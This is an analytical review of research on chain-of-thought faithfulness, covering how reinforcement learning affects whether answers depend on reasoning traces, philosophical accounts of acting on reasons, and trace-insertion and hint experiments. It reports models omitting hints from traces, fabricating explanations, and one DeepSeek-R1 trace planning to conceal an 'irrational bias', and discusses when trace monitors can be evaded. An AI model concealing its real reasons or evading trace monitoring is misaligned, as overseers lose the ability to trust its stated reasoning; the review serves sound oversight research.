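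Brauer and colleagues describe an argument by Emmons and colleagues that models struggle to evade a monitor that reads their traces when they need a trace to do the task. As models become able to do more without a trace, the argument covers fewer of the tasks they do today. Decisions that take little computation, such as following a hint, may already fall outside it.

The share of tasks that require a trace won't necessarily shrink as models improve, because people give stronger models harder work. For example, one model might handle 3 dependent steps without a trace and 100 with one, while its successor handles 10 without a trace and 1,000 with one. The successor no longer needs a trace for a 5-step problem, but it can now use one to handle a 500-step problem. How often it needs a trace in practice depends on which of these problems people give it.

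A model that becomes able to answer a question without a trace may or may not stop using the trace when it writes one. On recall questions, the probes and forced answers in "Reasoning Theater" suggest that models often have the answer before they write the trace. There is much less evidence about calculations that a model can do with or without a trace. Experimenters would need to find questions that the model can answer without a trace, insert mistakes into its traces for those questions, and check whether its final answers follow the mistakes.

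## Whether reinforcement learning makes answers depend on the trace

There are good arguments both for and against the idea that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes answers depend more on the trace.

Reinforcement learning should make a model's answers depend on its traces when writing out working helps it answer correctly. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 10% of the time when its trace is filler, and 60% of the time when it writes out working. The attempts with working earn more reward, so training makes them more common. If the model instead gets 90% right whatever it writes, working and filler earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to write anything useful or to use what it has written.

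Reinforcement learning can also strengthen only what a model already writes occasionally. If the model never writes useful working for a puzzle, the reward can't make that working more likely.

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes every token in the above-average responses more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely. Within a response, a sentence that didn't affect the answer gets the same credit as the calculation that produced the answer.

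### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to traces during this training. Their main measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a truncation test with a cut after every token. It compares the probability of the model's original answer at each cut, pₖ, with the probability after the complete trace, p_T. For a trace of T tokens,

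CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), then

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

For example, a question might ask how many 1s there are in the binary form of 45. Here are invented probabilities that two models answer "4", with cuts after sentences instead of tokens to keep the table short:

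| Last sentence before the cut | Model A: probability | Model A: JS | Model B: probability | Model B: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 45 is 32 + 13. | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 2. 13 is 8 + 5. | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| 3. 5 is 4 + 1. | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| 4. That makes four powers of two, so four 1s. | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| **CIR** | | **0.39** | | **0.002** |

Model A needs its trace to reach the answer, while model B could have answered almost at once. Yu and colleagues say that a CIR of 0 means the answer depends only on the question. Truncation cannot show this, because model B might still follow a mistake inserted into its trace. A high CIR can also be misleading, because sixteen sentences of padding at the start of model A's trace would raise its CIR from 0.39 to 0.63 without improving the reasoning.

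Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could follow the trace. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace can be sufficient even if the model that wrote it didn't use it, so SR doesn't measure causal dependence.

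### Results on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. The tasks included rotating matrices, counting letters and solving small sudokus. The model had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet learned to write long traces. It could reason for up to 1,024 tokens.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. SR fell on 17. Tasks that started low on either measure tended to end low. These results are good evidence that rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make a model depend on its trace. They aren't evidence that such training generally reduces dependence, because CIR did not fall on the other 21 tasks.

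Some of the trained models had almost stopped writing out their reasoning. After training on futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, which was the placeholder the prompt used to show where the trace should go.

To test whether the models needed traces for these tasks, Yu and colleagues trained more copies of Qwen2.5-3B to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate. So where the trace seemed to have little effect on the answer, a model could learn the task at least as well without one. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study because it doesn't rely on interrupting a trace.

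They also report that CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That fits the idea that training favours useful traces when they can improve accuracy a lot. However, across the 40 tasks, the correlation between gains in accuracy and gains in CIR was only 0.17 and not statistically significant. CIR can also rise without a 50-point gain in accuracy. On the hardest problems from the MATH test, it rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%.

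Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks. Qwen2.5-7B ended with higher SR on more of them, although its CIR was still close to zero on some. All of these models are small, and most of the tasks are short puzzles that a model could learn to solve in a single pass, so the results are weaker evidence about problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Why traces can grow longer

The training in those experiments sometimes shrank the trace to almost nothing, but it can also make traces much longer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in three Qwen3 models, which have two modes. In think mode, the model writes a long trace between special tags before it answers. In no-think mode, the prompt already contains an empty pair of tags, and the model still writes some working before its answer, but much less.

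Zhu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems in no-think mode, rewarding only correct answers. On 90 competition problems, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 43%. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common. They argue that much of the improvement came from the training reviving the model's think mode, an effect they call thinking leakage.

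Their best evidence is an experiment on the model's internal activations. They found eight directions in which the activations differed between the two modes, and reset the trained model's activations along those directions to the values from the original model. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain and cut the average response from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Resetting eight random directions had almost no effect.

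The reward never mentions length or style, so Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in how GRPO scores responses. In their version, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

If only one of five responses is right, the average reward is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.89, so the right response scores 1.6 / 0.89 = 1.79. A right answer therefore counts for more on a question that the model usually gets wrong. They then measured how closely the correct responses resembled think mode, by comparing them with responses drawn from the whole sample:

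| Correct responses out of five | Score of each correct response | How often a correct response was the more think-like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | 58% |
| 2 | +1.10 | 54% |
| 3 | +0.73 | 47% |
| 4 | +0.45 | 41% |

The responses with the largest scores were the most like think mode, probably because they tended to answer harder questions. Differences within each group of responses to the same question matter more, since GRPO compares responses within these groups. Correct responses there were also more like think mode than wrong ones, but only by 2 to 6 percentage points. A single training step with the real scores moved the model's activations slightly towards think mode, while a step with the scores shuffled within each group did not.

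This explains how a reward for correct answers can lengthen traces. It doesn't establish that the answers depend on the extra text, because Zhu and colleagues never cut or altered that text. Resetting the activations reduced both trace length and accuracy, so the model may have done worse because its traces were shorter, or because the activations affected its answers in some other way.

Training can also make a trace more informative to a reader without making the answer more dependent on it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested how well a second model could tell from a trace whether a factor such as a hint had influenced the answer. In two small reasoning models, this usually improved during the first 300 steps of training and then levelled off. Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention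 to the prompt, not to stronger reliance on the trace. Versions of the models that were easier to monitor often gave less attention to the trace when answering. Attention is only an indirect sign of what a model uses, but these results are a reason not to assume that answers depend more on traces that are more informative to a reader.

### Inserting an argument for a wrong answer

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) compared training methods by inserting errors into models' traces. The benchmark has 7,186 questions in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. Han and colleagues put this argument at the start of the tested model's trace and let the model continue.

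They call a model faithful on a question if it meets two conditions. Its reasoning and answer must agree, or the model must explain any change of mind, both with and without the insertion. The insertion must also change the conclusion of either the model's own reasoning or its answer. They use only questions where the model's original reasoning reached a different conclusion from the inserted argument. Here is how the definition would treat a model that originally argued for A and then receives an argument for B:

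| What the model does next | Faithful? |
|---|---|
| Continues the argument and answers B | Yes |
| Continues the argument but answers A without explanation | No |
| Argues for A without mentioning the flaw and answers A | No |
| Points out the flaw, argues for A and answers A | No |

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs from 12 openly available models were unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, and a lack of any causal influence was less common.

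To isolate the effect of training, they compared versions of two model families. Supervised training here means training a model to imitate example responses.

| Training | MiMo-7B: faithful | Olmo-3-7B: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 66% |
| Supervised training | 60% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59% | not tested |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 46% | 51% |

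Han and colleagues conclude that adding reinforcement learning after supervised training can reduce faithfulness. The drop is similar in both families, but it doesn't show that answers came to depend less on traces. A model that openly corrects the flaw counts as unfaithful because its conclusion hasn't changed (last row of the earlier table). Training that rewards correct answers should make a model better at recovering from a bad argument. That alone would lower its faithfulness score, even if the model recovered by writing out new reasoning and relying on it.

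Reinforcement learning on its own also left MiMo-7B almost unchanged, so any harmful effect must depend on the training that came before it. Between 42% and 74% of the questions qualified, depending on the model version, so the percentages don't all describe the same questions.

### Giving the model examples first

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, a few good examples beforehand might help. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended close to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers, and then applied the usual reinforcement learning. These are the approximate scores at the end:

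| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached 50–63% with the larger sets. So useful traces existed for these tasks, but reinforcement learning alone hadn't found them. The examples may also have taught the model how to solve the puzzles, which would raise accuracy whether or not it used its written steps. The rise in CIR suggests that it did use them.

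### Rewarding dependence directly

Yu and colleagues also added CIR to the reward:

total reward = reward for the answer + β × CIR

With β set to 1, CIR and SR both rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. The traces contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations, though their wording became less varied. Rewarding SR had similar benefits.

In *CRoS*, a separate team (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) got much worse results from the same idea. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Adding CIR to the reward cut the average trace to 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when they rewarded only the answer. The share of steps containing useful information fell from 52% to 31%, and accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles fell from 42% to 34%. Their explanation is that a model can raise its CIR by writing traces that are less useful, because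 an answer that is close to a guess changes easily when the trace is cut.

Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes had a different side effect, reducing the share of traces with signs of self-correction from 18% to 12%. The reward encourages a model to carry mistakes through to its answer, and a model that never checks its work will do so.

The two teams used different models and puzzles, so it isn't clear why one found more concrete working under a CIR reward and the other found less. But their disagreement shows that a higher score on a dependence test doesn't always mean better reasoning, particularly once a model has trained on that test.

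*CRoS* proposes scrambling the trace instead, which leaves every step in place but changes the order. The reward is larger when scrambling makes the original answer less likely:

score = log-probability of the answer after the original trace − average log-probability after scrambled traces

Only correct responses can earn this reward. Training with it raised accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles to 47% and kept traces at about 1,760 tokens. When a hint changed the model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace 34% of the time, compared with 19% after ordinary training.

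The score probably doesn't measure causal dependence in the trained model. The probabilities are calculated by a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the score reflects how that copy responds to the trace. Scrambling also moves the stated answer away from the end of the trace, where small models tend to copy it from. In experiments by He and colleagues, shuffling sentences barely affected Qwen3 models that clearly needed their traces, so a low score doesn't show that the answer is independent of the trace. The gains in accuracy and openness are real, but they may come from clearer, better-ordered writing rather than stronger dependence.

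The method also made the model more likely to follow misleading hints (22%, compared with 14% after ordinary training) and less likely to decline questions that have no answer. *CRoS* suggests that a model that relies more on its trace is more easily swayed by whatever the trace contains, in which case greater dependence is not always desirable.

### Weakening the direct path

Another approach keeps the reward the same but changes what the model learns from it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) let the model see the question as usual while it writes its responses. When they compute the training update, they stop the answer's tokens from attending directly to the question. The update can then strengthen the route from trace to answer, but it can't directly strengthen the direct route from question to answer. In a gentler version, the answer can still attend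 to the question during this computation, but training doesn't reinforce that connection.

Jia and colleagues tested these and two related methods on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic with hints, and code repair tasks in which a model could cheat by listing the expected outputs. They report that the methods made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the trace, and in some settings made models less likely to follow wrong hints. The methods discourage the direct path from question to answer but don't remove it from the trained model.

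A preliminary result from Jia and colleagues is a reason not to treat dependence and openness as the same thing. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89% of the time, compared with 54% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Yet hiding the trace affected the second model's answers more. Jia and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measure, but the second model may also have depended more on its trace and disclosed less in it.

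Before any of this work, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried to weaken the direct path through prompting alone. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, their model would ask when each band formed, answer those questions separately and then compare the dates. They also tested a simpler version in which the model wrote the same kind of questions and answers in one continuous trace. Here are the results for all three methods:

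| | Ordinary trace | Sub-questions in one trace | Sub-questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Truncation score (0 to 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The question-and-answer format alone produced most of the rise in sensitivity to mistakes, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it barely changed the truncation score, and it made the model more likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion. Only separate answering, which hides the suggestion from the model while it works on each part, improved all three measures of faithfulness.

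### The "causal bypass" study

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) say in the abstract of *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* that they penalised unfaithful reasoning and that answers were often still independent of the trace, which they call causal bypass. But the experiments they describe involve no penalty and no training. They told a model that someone would inspect its trace and asked it to write about evaluators and strategy, and its traces then contained more language of that kind.

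Their main causal test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on eight questions. They replaced the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a run without a trace, and measured how much less likely a fixed answer became. They compared this drop, D, with the drop C from making the same kind of replacement at random tokens outside the trace:

influence of the trace = (D − C) / (D + C), or 0 if C is larger

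The result was 0 for four of the eight questions, including both factual ones, and reached 0.56 for a logic question. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report an average of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, which doesn't match their table, where the average is 0.142. These figures are averages over the model's layers, and in both of the arithmetic questions they examined by layer, some layers had the maximum possible influence, 1.

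A more basic problem is that the model would almost never have given the answers the study tracked. If the study used natural logarithms, as is usual, even the most likely of the eight answers had a probability of about 1 in 200,000. A change in such a small probability is little evidence of what produces the answers the model actually gives. The study is therefore very weak evidence about causal bypass and no evidence about whether penalties work.

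### Limited access to the strongest models

Every before-and-after comparison in this section used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Developers have released some much larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, so researchers can edit those models' traces. They can seldom do this with models that companies offer only through their own services.

Han and colleagues explain that services offering language models often check that reasoning text sent back to the model is unaltered, for example by attaching a digital signature to it, so an outsider can't swap in a corrupted version. When Han's team instead pasted the flawed reasoning into a conversation, models frequently mistook it for something the user had written. Cui and colleagues' test of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had the same weakness.

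Developers don't face this obstacle with their own models. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning on a current model, a developer would need to run error-insertion tests on versions saved before and after the training, using the same questions for both. Some of those questions would need to be ones that both versions can answer without a trace.

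## Whether causal dependence amounts to acting on stated reasons

If those tests showed that a current model's answers followed the mistakes in its traces, the answers would causally depend on the traces, but the model might still not have given them for the reasons it wrote down. Philosophers have argued about the same distinction in people for decades, and their examples help show what an experiment would need to find.

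They also disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or acts at all. Even if it can have reasons, we still need to know what would connect its answer to the reasons in its trace.

### Having a reason and acting on it

A shop sells rice for £2.50 per kilogram in a 2 kg bag and £2.20 per kilogram in a 5 kg bag. Nadia knows this and buys the large bag. She has a good reason for buying it, but she may have picked it up only because it was nearer the door.

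Donald Davidson made this distinction central to the philosophy of action in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason for an action and perform it, he wrote, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". He argued that the difference is causal, so the price explains what Nadia did only if her belief about the price, together with her wish to save money, caused her to buy the bag. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought nothing else could explain how people have many reasons for what they do but act on only one.

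The dominant view, defended by Davidson, is that reasons explain actions by causing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers instead explain actions by the agent's goals, or by what made the action intelligible to the agent, without treating reasons as causes. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* objects that Davidson's supporters can explain why one reason prevailed over another only by saying that it was the stronger motive, which their opponents can also say.

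Davidson's article gives only necessary conditions for acting on a reason. If he is right, a trace that plays no part in causing an answer doesn't state the model's reason for it. He doesn't claim that whenever a reason causes an action, the agent acted on that reason.

A model's answer is often more like a judgement than an action, so what it means to believe something for a reason matters at least as much as what it means to act for one. Philosophers say that a belief is based on a reason when the person holds it for that reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) calls this connection the basing relation. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives the example of two students who both have strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will because of the evidence, while Barry believes he will because he hopes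 it is true.

*Epistemic Reasons II* adds the case of Jessie, who has groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion. The lesion is a reason why she has those beliefs, but it isn't her reason for them. Similarly, a row of dots that raises a model's accuracy helps to explain the answer but contains nothing that could be the model's reason for it. Dependence on the trace as a whole is therefore too weak a standard, and the answer has to depend on the trace's content.

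### Whether dependence is necessary

The most common accounts of basing are causal. In one version, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes counterfactual accounts, in which basing depends on what would have caused the belief in other circumstances.

A simple test of this kind fails when a belief is overdetermined. Suppose Nadia believes that the shop is shut because the lights are off and because a neighbour told her so. She would still believe it if she had only one of these reasons, so neither reason passes the test, yet she seems to believe it on the basis of both. Similarly, experiments that alter one step of a trace at a time can miss redundant steps.

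McCain (2012) argues that a causal account can handle such cases if it uses an interventionist theory of causation, on which causation depends on what would happen if someone changed one factor while holding others fixed. To test whether Nadia's belief rests partly on the lights, we would imagine that the neighbour had said nothing and consider whether switching the lights on would produce the belief. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they altered a step after corrupting the earlier ones. An overdetermined answer therefore depends on each reason in some circumstances, even if it doesn't in the actual ones.

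The philosopher Keith Lehrer offered a more serious challenge in 1971. His example is a lawyer whose client has been convicted of a series of murders. The lawyer trusts tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of one of the murders. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The crime is so horrible that the argument alone could not have convinced him or anyone else. Only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer held that the lawyer nevertheless knows, on the basis of the evidence, that his client is innocent of that murder.

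If Lehrer is right, a belief can rest on a reason that neither caused it nor sustains it. Lehrer returned to the example in three later books, and Korcz, in *Notes to The Epistemic Basing Relation*, records that Robert Audi published several objections to it in 1983. One natural objection is that the lawyer would have believed his client guilty if the cards had indicated guilt, however good the argument for innocence was. His belief therefore seems to depend on the cards, even though he has excellent evidence for it.

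A model could be in the lawyer's position. It might recall at once that 1,001 is not prime and then write that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. If an experimenter deleted the factorisation, the model would still give the same answer. On Lehrer's view, the factorisation might still justify the answer, provided the model understood that it proves the answer. But the factorisation would not have helped produce the answer, so someone who wanted to predict the model's next answer would do better to find out what it recalls.

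*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes three alternatives to the causal account. On a doxastic account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason seems good to the believer. On a dispositional account, the believer must be disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason. The third kind of account appeals to the reasons people would give if asked.

The dispositional account still requires a form of dependence, but it does not require reasons to be causes. *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* defends a non-causal theory in which basing a belief on a reason consists in counterfactual dependence or, more generally, in a disposition. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can therefore still care whether an answer changes when someone changes the trace.

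### Whether dependence is sufficient

Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that letting go would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he doesn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

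Alvin Plantinga imagines that he sees Sylvia and is so startled to realise it is her that he spills tea on his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause this belief, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

A trace could affect an answer in a similarly irrelevant way. Suppose a model has to choose between the two bags of rice, and its trace includes the sentence "The large bag costs £2.20 per kilogram." Deleting this sentence makes the model less likely to choose the large bag. That might be because of the price, or because the model tends to choose whichever bag its trace mentions more often. In the second case, the answer depends on the sentence but not on the reason it states, so a sentence giving the price as £2.80 would have helped the large bag just as much.

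It is harder to classify cases where a model copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning. Suppose the reasoning lists the prices of two bags and concludes that the large one is cheaper. If an experimenter changes only the conclusion to "So the small bag is cheaper" and the model chooses the small bag, it relied on the conclusion and not on the prices. But if the model wrote the original conclusion because of the prices, copying it could be an ordinary way of acting on them. Similarly, if Nadia compares the prices at home and reads only her shopping list in the shop, she still buys the large bag because it is cheaper.

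A better test is to change the premises in various ways and see whether the answer changes only when it should:

| Change to the trace | Answer that the reasons support |
|---|---|
| None | Large bag |
| The large bag costs £14, or £2.80 per kilogram | Small bag |
| Both prices double | Large bag |
| The same prices appear in different words | Large bag |
| The trace adds that the large bag is blue | Large bag |
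| The trace adds that half of the large bag will go off before anyone eats it | Small bag |

A model that favours the most frequently mentioned bag would fail the second row, and a model that gets confused by any edit would probably fail some of the middle rows. Passing all six rows would therefore be much better evidence that the answer follows the reasons than a single changed answer. The experimenter would still have to rule out the direct path, for example by putting the prices only in the trace.

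In *What Is Inference?* (2014), Paul Boghossian argues that causal dependence isn't enough for inference. He says a person who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it and must draw the conclusion because of that. In one of his examples, a depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", and this makes him think of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

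Boghossian's condition is hard to state precisely. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do, the person seems to need another inference to get from the premises and that belief to the conclusion. That inference would need a belief of its own, and so on without end. Boghossian suggests that inference may instead be a kind of rule-following that we may be unable to analyse further.

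A model that passed every row of the table would behave as if it took the prices to support its answer. But so would a simple spreadsheet with the right formula, and few people would say that a spreadsheet takes one thing to support another. The word "so" in the trace isn't good evidence either, because a model would also write it when arguing for an answer it had already settled on. Whether a model could meet the condition depends on what "taking" requires, and no test of the model's answers can determine that.

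### Injected thoughts

The fourth kind of account that Bondy describes is based on the reasons people would give if asked. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for their reasons after inserting a reason into their traces.

One experiment used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each had an item that nearly always appeared in the answer, in this case Einstein. A first-person thought about needing to avoid that item was inserted at the start of the trace, and the model continued reasoning from there. In the "extreme" version, the stated reason was that Einstein was human and that the model hated humans. In the "plausible" version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name.

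For each model and request, they collected 100 responses without an insertion and 100 with each version of the insertion, for a total of 45,000. After each of the 30,000 responses with an insertion, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. An automatic judge counted an explanation as an acknowledgement only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. In a check of 500 explanations, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time.

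| Model | Left the item out: no insertion | Left it out: extreme | Left it out: plausible | Acknowledged: extreme | Acknowledged: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.3% | 74% | 56% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.2% | 92% | 93% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 92% | 86% | 1% | 14% |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, and the effect persisted in a smaller test with lists of three or eight items. But the requests have no correct answer, so the same insertions might affect an answer in mathematics much less.

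Hao and colleagues report that in the follow-up, models failed to acknowledge extreme insertions more than 90% of the time. This is true of the three models together, but Qwen3-235B alone failed to acknowledge them 82% of the time. It acknowledged most of the plausible insertions, so non-disclosure was far from universal.

The percentages may also understate how often models acknowledged a reason they had followed. According to the described method, models were asked the question only when they had left the item out, but the results cover all 30,000 responses, including those that kept it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plausible insertion only 56% of the time. If all its acknowledgements came from those responses, it acknowledged the insertion in 63% of them, compared with 35% of all responses. The same correction would make little difference for the extreme insertions.

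The inserted thoughts also combined a decision with a reason, and the answers may have depended only on the decision. In one published response, the reason given for leaving out Einstein was DeepSeek-R1's supposed hatred of humans, but the model listed Curie, Bohr, Fermi, Feynman and Turing, who were also human. Someone acting on that reason could not have listed any of them. The two Qwen models left out the item about as often whether the reason was hatred or a mild concern about reputation, which also suggests that their answers depended mainly on the decision to leave it out. An experimenter could separate the effects of the decision and the reason by inserting each without the other.

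This makes the false explanations harder to interpret. One model said it left Einstein out because he overshadowed other scientists. It fabricated that reason, which appeared nowhere in the inserted thought. But if hatred of humans had no influence on the list either, citing it would not have given the true reason. The accurate answer would have been that the model's reasoning contained an instruction to avoid Einstein.

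In two published cases, the system prompt stated that DeepSeek-R1's trace was private and that users could not see it without permission. In one, when asked about Einstein, the model wrote in its trace that it could not reveal its "irrational bias" and planned a more respectable explanation. In the other, it planned to defend an omission as a deliberately provocative choice and never wrote that it was hiding its real reason. The first case shows a model planning to conceal something, but the prompt may have encouraged it to treat the trace as confidential.

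In a single example about American presidents, DeepSeek-R1's response to the same hostile passage also depended on where Hao and colleagues put it. When the passage was in the user's message, the model wrote that the user wanted to exclude Lincoln. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to "the assistant's think section". The model continued in the first person and called the exclusion its own decision only when the passage was in the trace. This suggests that a model can adopt a planted decision as its own, at least in what it writes, but one example can't show how reliably this happens.

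The researchers also looked in Qwen3-8B's activations for patterns linked to traits such as sycophancy and dishonesty while the model explained itself. The match reached 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.41 for dishonesty. These values are weak evidence of deliberate deception because they are the highest across many requests and the main analysis has no comparison with truthful explanations.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

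Other experiments add something to the prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). One of its tests, as described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues), reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

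In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied the same approach to two newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where the model used them. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rates were lower on GPQA than on the easier MMLU, by a relative 44% for Claude and 32% for DeepSeek-R1. Outcome-based reinforcement learning at first made the traces somewhat more likely to mention the hints, but the improvement soon levelled off.

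The lower rates on GPQA are consistent with the finding that models depend more on their traces for harder questions, because a hint can make a hard question easy. A model that follows a hint doesn't have to work out the answer, so it can answer without writing about how it chose.

When a trace omits a hint, the model may still have acted on the reasons it did state. Suppose a friend recommends a flat to Nadia. She might immediately decide to take it, then list its advantages to justify herself. Or she might look at the flat more carefully because of the recommendation, then take it for its advantages. Either way, a list that doesn't mention the friend is incomplete, but in the second case it states the reasons she acted on.

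### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues take the strict side in the dispute over omissions. They require a faithful trace to be sound, causally relevant and complete. If the model would give the same answer with a statement replaced by its opposite, they consider the statement irrelevant and exclude it from the justification. They expect the trace to disclose the relevant causes, but not to record every internal operation.

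These conditions are too demanding for acting on a stated reason, because people often act on unsound reasons. The test of relevance also excludes any reason that another reason makes redundant, such as the neighbour's remark that the shop was shut.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits the hint is often merely incomplete. Besides their experiment with switched traces, they took traces that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots, leaving the hint in the question. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases. The rate reached 60% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model when the hint was a pattern of black squares, and 72% in larger models. In those cases, the hint alone wasn't enough to produce the hinted answer, so the trace must have contributed. In most other cases, the model gave the same answer without the trace.

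One method makes a model unlearn a single reasoning step by adjusting its parameters. At least half of the testable traces from one Llama model had a step whose unlearning changed the answer. But the method measures the answer the model gives without a reasoning trace, so it shows that the model drew on the knowledge in that step, not that it used the written step.

Their main evidence for incompleteness is that models sometimes mention the hint if they get more attempts. For each question, let n be the number of attempts in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and c the number of those whose traces mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

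faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With the hint from a Stanford professor, Google's gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts. The two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the black squares, or with the answer hidden in metadata, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the rising scores point to incomplete reports, not to models that are only occasionally faithful. That doesn't follow, because the score can never fall as the number of attempts (k) increases. If a model mentions the hint in 4 of 32 attempts, it scores 0.125 with one attempt and 0.95 with 16, whatever explains the four mentions. The flat curves for the other hints could mean that the models almost never mention them. Also, only 36% of the traces that the judge flagged as mentioning the hint did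 so, and a single false alarm among 16 attempts counts as a success.

The switched traces are better evidence. With metadata that directly revealed the answer, the hint's direct effect on the answer was generally larger than its effect through the trace, as one would expect if the trace was a rationalisation. With the black squares, the effect through the trace was generally larger. For Qwen3-32B with the metadata hint, the traces made the hinted answer less likely, so the reasons in them were not what led the model to switch.

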